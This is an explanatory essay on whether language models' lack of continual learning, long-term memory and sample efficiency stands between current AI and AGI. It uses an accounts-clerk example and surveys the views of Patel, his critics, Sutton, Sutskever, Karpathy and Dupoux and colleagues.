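# Continual learning, memory and sample efficiency: do they stand between current AI and AGI?

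## What does a deployed model learn, remember and forget?

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities, by any mechanism. People do it throughout their working lives. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do little of it after release. Their weights, the numbers set during training, no longer change, and most of what happens in one conversation has no effect on the next. These models are also trained on far more text than any person hears or reads in a lifetime.

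Researchers disagree about how far these limits stand in the way of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do for pay. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports in *Teaching AI to learn* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck and thinks it will remain one beyond the next few years. But it also reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

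### What can change after release

A neural network consists of many simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs come close to what its developer wants.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model's task at this stage is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Post-training then refines the model. Some of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the developer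 rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human ratings. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the result, for instance whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

All of this changes the weights, and it normally stops at release. Running the finished model doesn't change them. As Transformer points out, a user who tells a chatbot that it did well has no effect on the weights. Given current methods, that is probably a good thing, since malicious users could otherwise teach the model whatever they liked. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), most agents run on models with frozen weights because updating them repeatedly is expensive and complex.

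The context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time, does change. It includes the user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output. A model can adapt to instructions, examples or feedback in that window without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The window's contents are lost when the session ends unless a person or program saves them. The usual way to do this is with external memory, meaning notes, files or a searchable store that a system writes to and later reads back into its context window. A chatbot that brings up last month's conversation is normally reading from such a store.

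Developers also alter weights between releases by fine-tuning an existing model on batches of newer data they have selected, and users then receive the updated version. Weight updating in use means that a deployed model's weights change because of the inputs it receives, and this exists mostly in research. The Rio Times article *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one attempt, in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The newspaper found no independent replication.

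### A clerk and a model in month six

Suppose a firm's accounts department takes on a new clerk and a model in the same week to do the same work. In the first few days, both approve payment of what turns out to be a pro forma invoice, a preliminary bill sent before the real one. A supervisor stops the payment and explains that this supplier always bills twice and that only the second bill should be paid. In the sixth month, a different supplier sends a pro forma invoice.

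The clerk has probably forgotten the supervisor's words and perhaps the name of the first supplier, but still expects such documents to turn up, checks for them out of habit, and knows which colleague to ask. This is more useful than remembering the words or the name, and six months of handling other invoices has sharpened the clerk's expectations, habits and sense of whom to ask. The clerk may instead have forgotten the whole episode, as people sometimes do.

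In week one, the model had the correction in its context window and could apply it for the rest of that session. In month six, its weights are unchanged and its window contains nothing about pro forma invoices, so it is as likely to approve the payment as it was on the first day. The firm's server may well hold a log of the original conversation, but the log has no effect on the model until someone puts it back into the window or uses it in a training run.

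The simplest remedy is for the system to write down a rule at the end of the week-one session and search its notes in month six. The note has to state the lesson at the right level of generality, since one that names only the first supplier may never come up when the second one bills. The search then has to find the note, and the model has to judge correctly whether it applies. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on notes and summaries as memory, describes the model Kimi K2.5 getting this last step wrong by treating saved notes as important in conversations where they were irrelevant.

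Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested something close to the clerk's case. They gave two models 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with about 700 policy documents to search, and ran every task four times. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout. Without a memory, Mistral Large solved 6 tasks in the first round and did no better in later ones. When it was shown the correct sequence of actions once after each failure and wrote a rule into an external store, it improved from 9 tasks in the first round to 23 in the fourth. When it was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, it went from 5 to 14. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 26 to 48 with corrections, while without memory it started at 22 and stayed about level.

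So a frozen model can benefit from a correction, at least when the same task returns. But the authors work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition only once. The feedback was also always right, although supervisors are sometimes wrong. Even so, after Mistral Large solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved that task again in the next round only 65% of the time. The underlying tasks also stayed the same between rounds, and only the customers' conversations varied. The clerk's problem in month six is similar to the first one but not identical.

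The second route is a longer context. Instead of condensing week one into a rule, the firm could keep everything in the window. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) assumes that a person hears and sees an average of 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, a clerk meets roughly two million words in six months, or 125 working days of eight hours. According to Transformer, the largest windows hold one to two million tokens, so those words would fill or overflow them, even without counting everything on the clerk's screen that is not prose. When a window fills up, many systems replace the older part with a summary written by the model. This step, known as compaction, again leaves the model with a note in place of the full record of the older work.

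The third route is retraining. The firm, or the model's developer, collects the corrections and trains the model on them, so that the lesson is stored in the weights and the model doesn't have to look it up. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes a start-up called Trajectory that already sells this as a service. Its customers connect an openly available model to their work applications and gather data on its performance, and the platform retrains it automatically. Low-rank adaptation, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The known danger of retraining is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data alone.

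Notes and retraining can also be used in sequence through distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or of itself when it has extra context. Askell and colleagues (2021) used the second kind in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed a long instruction before many text samples and recorded a model's 50 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained models to give the same probabilities without the instruction. In the accounts department, the instruction would be the note about pro forma invoices, and the trained model would behave as if the note were always there.

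The model has an advantage over the clerk in sharing what it learns. The clerk has to explain a lesson before anyone else can use it, but when a firm runs a hundred copies of a model, a lesson from one copy can reach the rest through a shared store or a joint training run. Pooling the experience of many deployed copies to improve the model they all share is called fleet learning. Different models can also share notes. When Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large read the store that Claude Sonnet 5 had built up, Mistral Large's success rate on a single attempt rose from 6.4% to 28.9%.

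### Three gaps that people run together

Complaints about the model in month six usually mix three shortcomings. It did not learn on the job, meaning that it did not get better at the work by doing it. It had poor long-term memory, so it kept no record of week one. It also had low sample efficiency, meaning that it needed a lot of data or practice to reach a given level of skill. If the firm had tried to train the lesson into the model's weights, one explanation would hardly have been enough. A system can have any one of these faults without the others.

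A system can have memory without learning. One that stored every invoice, email and conversation since week one, and could retrieve any of them on request, might still approve the second supplier's pro forma invoice, because the words "pro forma" appear nowhere in the archive next to that supplier's name. *Continual Learning*, an essay on the missing pieces of AGI, distinguishes storing experiences from using them to refine one's internal picture of the world. The bank experiment may show the same gap. Tasks late in the first round ran with a store already full of rules from earlier tasks, yet the models with a memory did about as well in that round as those without. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules, and that may be the whole explanation. The gains came from meeting the same task again, and the experiment did not test whether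 they extend to new kinds of task.

The word "memory" covers both retrieving stored knowledge and storing new knowledge. Models hold far more knowledge in their weights than any person, as *Are we in a continual learning overhang* stresses, but they do not add to it from experience. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately. It divides human cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each, including the storage of new long-term memories and the retrieval of existing ones. Its examples of storage include summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) both scored 4 out of 10 for retrieval and 0 for storage. The zero calls for some caution because, as *Continual Learning* notes, the paper gives little detail on how it scored each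 ability. *A Definition of AGI* also treats long contexts and searchable stores as workarounds that hide the deficit, whereas someone who accepts a good set of notes as memory would score the same systems higher.

A model that learns continually, without catastrophic forgetting, can still learn too slowly to be useful. Suppose a firm's model updates its weights every night from that day's corrections and never loses an old skill. If it needs 5,000 corrected examples to handle pro forma invoices reliably, and the firm receives ten a year, it will take 500 years to learn the task.

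A model's sample efficiency is low in training but high within a session. Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model in training. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient, since the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student may try a textbook problem once or twice. Within a session, however, one explanation from the supervisor in the context window may be enough for the model to handle the next invoice correctly.

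These two facts are compatible because the quick adaptation in the window draws on weights that took trillions of tokens to form, much as an experienced accountant can pick up a new firm's rules in an afternoon. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats the context as "fast" weights and the model's parameters as "slow" ones. A method that adjusted both needed up to three times fewer samples on reasoning tasks than reinforcement learning on the slow weights alone. The accounts department can teach the model a lesson in the window with one explanation, but something has to carry that lesson into every later session. Training the lesson into the weights would make it last, but is expensive.

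The expense of training a skill matters less if many people use it. As Patel observes, a developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. This works for double-entry bookkeeping, but not for the habits of one firm's suppliers, which few people need to know and on which nobody outside the firm has data.

### Why the answer moves forecasts of AGI

A forecast of AGI's arrival gives the probability that a system will meet a particular definition of AGI by a particular date. For example, it might give a 50% chance that some system will do nearly all paid cognitive work by a given year. People often quote only the year at which the probability reaches 50%. Such forecasts rely heavily on extrapolating measured trends, and a trend in mathematical skill, for example, is not direct evidence of whether a model will remember a correction six months into deployment.

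If AGI needs several abilities, it arrives when the last of them does. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that everything except learning on the job will be in place by 2032, and an independent 40% chance that learning on the job will be solved by then. If AGI requires both, the chance of AGI by 2032 is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If notes, long contexts and advance training make learning on the job unnecessary, the chance is 50%. A forecaster who thinks these two cases are equally likely gets 35%. All three figures assume the same pace of progress on everything else.

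The 40% is the hard number to estimate. *Continual Learning* argues that it cannot be estimated at all, because the ability is at zero and there is no record of gradual improvement to extrapolate from. That seems too strong now that experiments such as the bank study produce learning curves, though those curves measure the use of notes on recurring tasks and may be of little use for estimating the rest. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, by contrast, suggests that AGI could come sooner than most people expect if current techniques for continual learning scale up and no other major obstacle appears.

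Whether the inability to store new memories blocks AGI also depends partly on how AGI is defined. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, a system with this gap cannot score above 90 out of 100, and AGI requires 100, so the gap blocks AGI by definition. They add that their score does not directly predict automation. If AGI is defined in terms of paid work, the answer depends on how much of that work resembles the case of the clerk's second supplier.

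## Why would a learning gap delay AGI?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in a June essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that every job contains a lot of work like the second supplier's invoice. He was disagreeing with podcast guests such as Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic. Bricken had told him to expect AI to automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on each task is easy enough to collect. Patel guessed that if progress stalled, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) extended the argument to the way AI companies train their models.

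He does not number his steps, but they amount to this:

1. Much of a worker's value comes from skills and context specific to the job, which the worker picks up over months.
2. Current models do not pick these up.
3. Nothing else supplies them, whether longer context, written notes or training each skill in advance.
4. Real learning on the job will take years to develop.

Therefore broad automation is years away, even if models grow much more capable at set tasks.

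The argument depends most on premise 3, because a good enough substitute would make learning on the job unnecessary. The premise also has to hold for the tools of the next several years, but Patel could only try those available in 2025.

His standard for AGI matters too. In December he described it as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. A model that did 90% of the tasks in every office job and left the rest to a person would not automate any job completely. It could still change the economy a great deal, but by this standard, even a small amount of job-specific work that models can't do could delay AGI.

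### Patel's evidence

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to help produce his podcast. He asked the models to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, find clips worth posting and sometimes write an essay with him, passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model, but he rated the results 5 out of 10.

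His larger problem was that the models did not improve. He could rewrite their standing instructions but found no way to give general feedback that a model would build on. His human editors became very good by noticing many small things about what the audience likes and what excites him. So he still hires a person for the transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite them.

The models did adapt within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he replaced a paragraph with his own version and told the model, it could make good suggestions for the next. It lost this grasp of his style when the session ended. Summarising the session did not fully solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an optimisation that it and Patel had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

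All this is one user's experience with mid-2025 models, on work he graded himself. It is reasonable evidence that those models did not learn his job, but much weaker evidence about other people's jobs.

Patel uses an analogy to explain why better instructions would not have helped. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead gives each student one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Patel says nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however much the teacher refined the notes.

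The analogy fits some work better than other work. Much of playing an instrument is hard to put into words, whereas the rule about pro forma invoices takes one sentence. Written rules helped Mistral Large in the bank experiment, at least when the same tasks were repeated. A video editor's sense of what will hold an audience may be closer to playing the saxophone. The argument works only if such skills make up a good part of most jobs. Patel's editors are an example, but he has no measurement of how typical they are.

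The December essay adds an example from biology. A biologist said her recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply overlooks that human workers are valuable because they can learn each new task from an explanation or from experience, and then generalise. A working day contains a hundred tasks that require judgement and local knowledge, and they change from one day to the next. The trained model would fit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the laboratory's next small task would need another training pipeline.

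Patel accepts that a model could learn to recognise macrophages, but thinks building a pipeline for the purpose would take more effort than it saved. His case therefore weakens as it gets easier to teach a model each new task. If the biologist could put a dozen labelled images into a model's context window and get reliable answers, she would need no pipeline, but Patel does not report that anyone tried this.

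### A dilemma about training in advance

By December AI companies were spending heavily on reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel and receives a score. Patel thought this spending conflicted with the belief that AGI was close. People do not have to rehearse every piece of software they might use before they start work. If models will soon learn on the job too, he argued, training them in advance on each skill is pointless, and if they will not, AGI is not near.

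Patel supports this by quoting the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to expert systems, an older approach to AI in which companies paid experts to turn their thinking into code. Millidge took the need for so much costly human-made material as a sign that models still lack the core of learning, and moved his AGI forecast slightly later. Patel sees the same problem in robotics. A person with very little training can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. Developers have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry because they lack software that learns as a person does.

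The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that training models in advance could be a step toward models that learn on the job. In that case, the training would be worth doing even if models could soon learn for themselves.

One such bridge is automated AI research. A company could train models on checkable tasks until they can do a researcher's work, then run a million copies to find out how to build a model that learns from experience. Patel calls this "super implausible" because the automated researchers would have to solve a problem that has occupied people for the better part of a century, while lacking a capacity for learning that children have. But a system can work on an ability it lacks. Many AI experiments also end in a score that a program can check, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is best suited to such work. However, researchers choose their experiments with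 judgement built up over years, which is the sort of skill premise 1 is about. Patel's objection makes this bridge less likely but doesn't rule it out.

He also argues from the companies' behaviour. They train models to make consultants' slides, which isn't necessary for automating AI research, so he concludes that they expect models to go on learning poorly on the job. This inference is weak, because a company that expects a breakthrough in three years still has to attract customers until then, and some customers want slides. The company may also be unsure when the breakthrough will come and spend money preparing for both an early and a late one.

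A more direct way to close the gap would be to teach a model how to learn. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says AI companies are betting that a model trained on enough different tasks will get better at handling unfamiliar ones. If they are right, models trained in more environments should pick up a new tool faster, with no further training.

Training models in advance could still be worthwhile after they learn to learn, because many users share the cost. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers but not for knowledge specific to one company, and that exception restates premise 1. The second half of the dilemma assumes premise 3. The dilemma is a problem for anyone who expects AGI within a few years and also thinks models must first practise every skill separately, but it gives other people no new reason to accept the premises.

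### Does the fault lie with the user?

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that much of Patel's trouble came from how he set up his tools. He calls it a "Skill Issue", slang for a problem that is the user's fault. He suggests that if a few paragraphs of Patel's own writing are enough to make a model useful, Patel could start each session with a curated set of examples. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimisation, a user can add a comment explaining why the optimisation is there, and the model will see it whenever it considers a change. Mowshowitz thinks that memory features and low-rank adaptation could also handle the kind of preferences Patel wanted a model to learn.

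Mowshowitz also doubts the saxophone analogy. A user can give a model up to millions of tokens of instructions and build new tools for it. The user can also start over with the same "student", in the same mental state, as many times as needed, which no music teacher can do.

Mowshowitz had not tested most of this. He writes that he does not know whether the code comments work yet, and that he could get the rest working if he had a team and focused on it. His comparison with human training is stronger. Many employees are not worth their salary for years, and an American doctor goes through college, medical school and residency first. Few firms have invested that much in setting up a model for one job. Mowshowitz also cites an estimate by Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with a little less than half of the learning on the job. This estimate is poor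 evidence because it is a model's guess, and if correct it would also support Patel's first premise.

In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* (2025), Daniel Miessler, who writes technical tutorials and essays, says more bluntly that most of the AI enthusiasts he knows put in a hundred hours every week or two. He calls losing one's preferences after each session "Level 0 of the AI skill tree", because built-in memory and personalisation features already prevent it. It sounded to him as though Patel was using chatbots in a browser and starting over each time.

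But Patel's June essay also discusses standing instructions and Claude Code's summaries, so this diagnosis is at best incomplete. Miessler concedes that AI cannot yet fully replace a high-end video editor, and he gives no results of his own on the podcast tasks. He is right that memory features can keep information between sessions, such as a note that Patel likes short sentences, but that does not necessarily mean the model will edit better in its sixth month than in its first.

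Patel's likely answer is in his August 2026 essay *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, where he returns to the saxophone example, this time with an endless queue of students who each leave notes for the next. He thinks no notes they could write would let a newcomer play well on the first try: "At some point, you have to accumulate the experience into the brain." For the same reason, he doubts that models can do whole jobs as competently as people if they can carry only text files from one session to the next.

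The macrophage story suggests that a learning gap could also delay AGI because someone has to choose the examples, write the comments and notice what a summary has left out for each new task. A good human editor does most of this without being asked. Mowshowitz expects that once firms find better methods, others will be able to copy them, which would reduce the work of setting up a model but not eliminate it.

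A skilled user could settle part of this dispute by setting up the podcast tasks with every available memory tool, keeping the same model for six months and seeing whether its work improved. Neither Patel nor his two critics report having done this.

### Which premise does each opponent deny?

Some opponents deny premise 1, that much of a worker's value is specific to the job. Matt Reardon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Patel of thinking that the work closest to him is harder than average to automate. Mowshowitz adds that Patel is an exceptional performer, and that most hours of white-collar work are not bespoke and do not give the worker subtle knowledge.

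Miessler mainly denies premise 2. He thinks that current products already retain what they learn about a user, and that Patel had not turned the feature on.

People who argue that other methods can substitute for learning deny premise 3. Mowshowitz takes this position for most of his reply, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Bricken would collect data on each task beforehand instead of having the AI learn on the job.

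Others accept that models must learn on the job but deny premise 4, that this will take years. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, generally leans towards longer timelines but thinks this limit could last only until someone discovers a trick, as happened when developers used reinforcement learning to improve step-by-step reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to speed up AI research so much that flexible learning arrives soon after models outperform human programmers. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* cites recent research on updating weights as a reason to expect it earlier. Patel expects AI companies to release weak early versions of continual learning and then need another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level.

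Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with much of the argument but doubts that learning is the main thing holding models back. In mid-2025 he thought that models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused or being bad at acting as agents. He also saw their weakness at learning as a matter of degree. He thought they were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each update, but were improving at both.

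## What do leading researchers think is missing?

Most of the well-known researchers Patel interviewed in late 2025 agreed with him that current models lack something basic, but they disagreed about what. Richard Sutton put goals first, Ilya Sutskever put generalization first, and Andrej Karpathy listed several deficits, including continual learning. Dario Amodei, whom Patel interviewed in February 2026, thought existing methods might be enough.

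### Sutton on goals and surprise

Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, won the 2024 Turing Award. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and bases his case against language models on that definition. An agent with a goal acts, sees whether the result was better or worse than it expected, and adjusts. A language model in pretraining learns to predict what a person would say next. On this view, nothing in that task makes one reply right and another wrong, so the model would have no standard for learning from later conversations even if its weights could still change.

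Patel objected that a language model does predict the next token, and that training corrects it when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, and that the model does not predict how the world will respond. He argued that a chatbot can give a sensible answer when asked what a person is likely to say next, but will not change if the person says something else. Patel replied that models do change course within a session, for instance when one abandons its first approach to a mathematics problem, but this did not persuade Sutton. The two seem to disagree about whether an adjustment counts as learning if it disappears when the session ends.

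The claim that models have no goals is harder to defend, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives them one. Sutton granted this for mathematics, where a model can aim to find a proof. He set the case aside because mathematics only works out the consequences of assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions from the world. Coding agents fall somewhere in between. They run a program, read the error message and try again, and in training they can earn a reward when the program passes its tests. Sutton's objection therefore applies fully to pretraining but only partly to models trained this way, which still lack a reward that keeps changing them after release.

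Sutton wants an agent that learns from a lifelong stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Its knowledge would consist of predictions about that stream, which it could check at any time against what happens next. In real jobs, rewards may come years after the actions that earned them, and he would handle this with temporal difference learning, a method he invented. For example, when a chess program captures a piece, its estimated chance of winning rises, and that rise reinforces the move long before the game ends. Patel doubted that a reward could convey everything an employee picks up about clients and colleagues. Sutton agreed that reward would supply a small part of this knowledge, and the agent would learn most of what it knows by seeing what its actions lead to.

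Sutton had made a similar case in an April 2025 paper with his former student David Silver. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites that paper for the concern that models cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge without interacting with an environment. Sutton has also shown an audience a video of a baby crawling around and examining toys, and NUS News reports that he defined experience there as "the data you get when you interact with the world".

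### Is human text a bad place to start?

Patel thinks a language model could be the starting point for an agent that learns from experience. Training on human text lets it get some answers right, and rewards can then improve it. Sutton conceded that the plan isn't bad in principle, but he objected to it on historical grounds. He argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods relying on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it, though he called his psychological explanation for this speculative. One of his examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved on its predecessor by learning without human knowledge.

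This pattern is a reason to expect that something will eventually overtake language models. It is weaker evidence that language models will fall short of AGI, since they could do most paid cognitive work before a better learner replaced them. In his later thoughts on the interview, Patel maintained that imitation is "continuous with and complementary to" learning from rewards.

The two also disagreed about children. Patel thought that infants copy the sounds their mothers make. Sutton saw only trial and error, and said that imitation is not a basic process of animal learning. The research that Dupoux and colleagues review gives some support to each view. Infants' first vocal experiments do not resemble the speech around them, and children with hearing loss make them too. Infants also do not begin to move about by copying how adults walk. But psychologists have documented imitation in children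 and in several other species.

Patel's better example was seal hunting in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so young hunters have to learn it by copying their elders. Sutton accepted this but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. He said that if scientists understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He may be right, but that small addition includes most of the skills employers pay office workers for, such as accounting.

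### The big world hypothesis

Sutton supported Patel's argument most directly when Patel asked how an agent could absorb all the context of a new job. Sutton answered with the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is so large that nobody can teach an agent everything in advance. He said people become useful at work because they encounter their own part of the world, where they learn what the people they work with like rather than what the average person likes.

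Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, presents the hypothesis more technically. The world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximations. Suppose a model has learned every supplier's billing habits perfectly by January. In March, a supplier buys new software and stops sending pro forma invoices. A rule that was right in January now holds up a valid payment, which more training before January could not have prevented.

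The hypothesis is plausible, and it counts against any plan to train a model on everything beforehand. But it does not establish where a system must store what it learns later. Saving a note about the supplier's software in a file is also an update. Sutton told Patel that in a continual learning system such information "just goes into the weights", which describes the design he prefers. Patel's premise 3 also requires showing that other designs will fail, and Sutton's remark does not show that.

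Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn this way, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that language models cannot. Silver also has a new lab, whose backers include Sequoia, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'*. The mistake in that title is synthetic data, meaning training data that a model or simulator generates. If every simulator is far simpler than the world, an agent that learns from one will miss whatever the simulator leaves out.

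Oak Lab aims to build a model with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton had outlined a design in an August 2025 talk, summarised in *The OaK Architecture* (2025) from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Every component of the system learns continually, and the system keeps forming new abstractions from its experience. Each weight also has its own learned step size, which determines how far the weight moves at each update, so some weights could stay nearly still while others change quickly. Sutton thinks that related ideas make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". For now this is a research programme, and a demonstration at anything like that scale would be much better evidence than a stated target.

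### Sutskever on generalization

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion and is trying to find something better than the usual methods. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Sutskever begins by asking why models do very well on hard tests, yet may introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when the user complains.

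Sutskever thinks part of the explanation is how companies choose their reinforcement learning tasks. Researchers want good test scores at release, so they build training tasks that resemble the tests. This would do little harm if models generalised well, because the skill would carry over to ordinary work. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever says that models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

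The analogy makes the puzzle less strange but does not identify its cause. The second student has a quality that Sutskever calls "it" but does not explain. The first student's trouble might come from a poor choice of exercises, which a company could fix by training models on a wider range of tasks. Sutskever thinks the problem is more fundamental, and says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

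Evolution could explain why people need so little training, and Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is already so good. But our ancestors did no algebra or coding, and people still learn both quickly and reliably. He infers that people probably have a better general method of learning, not just inherited knowledge. The inference is reasonable but not secure, since algebra may rely on older abilities such as language and spatial reasoning, which evolution had time to shape.

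Sutskever also discusses a more specific gap, the lack of feedback during a task. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates how well things are going along the way, so the model can learn from a mistake before it reaches the end. Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve this purpose in people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. The idea is close to Sutton's chess example, but Sutskever thinks a model can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. In his view, better value functions would save computation but would not solve the generalization problem.

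He says he has ideas about the missing principle but cannot discuss them, because companies no longer share such things freely. Outsiders can therefore assess only his account of the problem. He also says neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the problem harder.

Sutskever named generalization as the most fundamental problem, though Transformer lists him as agreeing with Patel about continual learning. He did call Patel's emphasis on continual learning correct, and he pictures a future superintelligence as a very able 15-year-old who goes out and learns a profession.

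### Karpathy's longer list

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objected to the industry's talk of a "year of agents" and said it would be the decade of agents. Willison (2025) points out that this depends on a demanding definition of an agent. Karpathy means something like an employee or intern one might hire, not just a model that uses tools. He lists continual learning as one of several things still missing, so solving it alone would not be enough to produce such an agent.

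Fortune (2025) described the interview as sobering and reported Karpathy's warning that companies exaggerate what their agents can do. He is less pessimistic about the approach itself than Sutton is, and said that "The problems are tractable, but they're still difficult". According to The Next Web, Karpathy has made the best-known case against Sutton's view. He compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing, unlike animals, which learn from experience, and he considers improving these models a legitimate path. On this view, AGI could be a long way off and still not require a new kind of system.

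### Who decides what to learn?

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik did the research for their March 2026 paper while working at Meta, which develops its own AI models. They write that models learn "essentially nothing" after deployment, but their main complaint is that, before deployment, engineers choose the data, decide the order of training, set the rewards and check the results. The researchers describe this as outsourcing learning to human experts. A toddler with a new toy can try things at random, watch another child or follow a parent's instructions, and can switch between these without anyone arranging it.

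They propose a design with three parts. System A learns from observation, by predicting parts of its input from other parts. Pretraining on text is an example, and so is an infant's growing specialisation in human faces between six and nine months of age. It works well with large amounts of data, but it cannot choose what to look at next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns from action, as a child does when learning to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts and a clear reward.

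System A can give System B a compact picture of the world, so System B has fewer possibilities to try. System B can find more informative data for System A. But in a language model the two barely interact, because a long stage of System A learning comes before a separate stage of System B learning.

System M would do a job that engineers do in current AI. It would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction error and decide which system should learn, from what, and when. Something similar happens in animals during sleep, when the brain shuts off most sensory input and learns from replayed memories. In the accounts department, System M would detect an invoice that did not match expectations, ask the supervisor about it and give the answer extra weight in training.

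The authors would not write System M by hand. They suggest a search on two timescales, modelled on evolution and individual development. A set of numbers φ plays the part of a genome. It fixes M and the starting states A₀ and B₀. During one simulated life, the agent updates its two learning systems again and again:

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

At the end, a fitness function scores the whole life, and an outer process adjusts φ to improve the score. This takes an enormous amount of computation because each life provides only one data point for φ. The authors expect such a search to need millions of lives, each with millions of data points, which makes at least a trillion data points in total.

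The paper contains no experiment, and its authors call the design a tentative blueprint. They think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away. Such learning is a higher bar than AGI defined as the ability to do paid work, since an office assistant doesn't have to direct all its own learning from the start. Their estimate is therefore little help in predicting when a model might learn to handle one firm's invoices. They acknowledge newer methods that adapt a model while it is in use, but regard them as minor variations on a rigid system.

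### One missing piece or several?

These critics would judge the same advance differently. Suppose the firm's model updated its weights every night from the supervisor's corrections, without forgetting anything. That would answer much of Patel's complaint. Sutskever would want to know whether one correction was enough, and whether it carried over to the second supplier. Sutton would ask whether the model could learn from the consequences of its own payments when no supervisor was there to correct it. Dupoux and colleagues would still consider the system incomplete if an engineer had to decide which corrections went into the nightly update.

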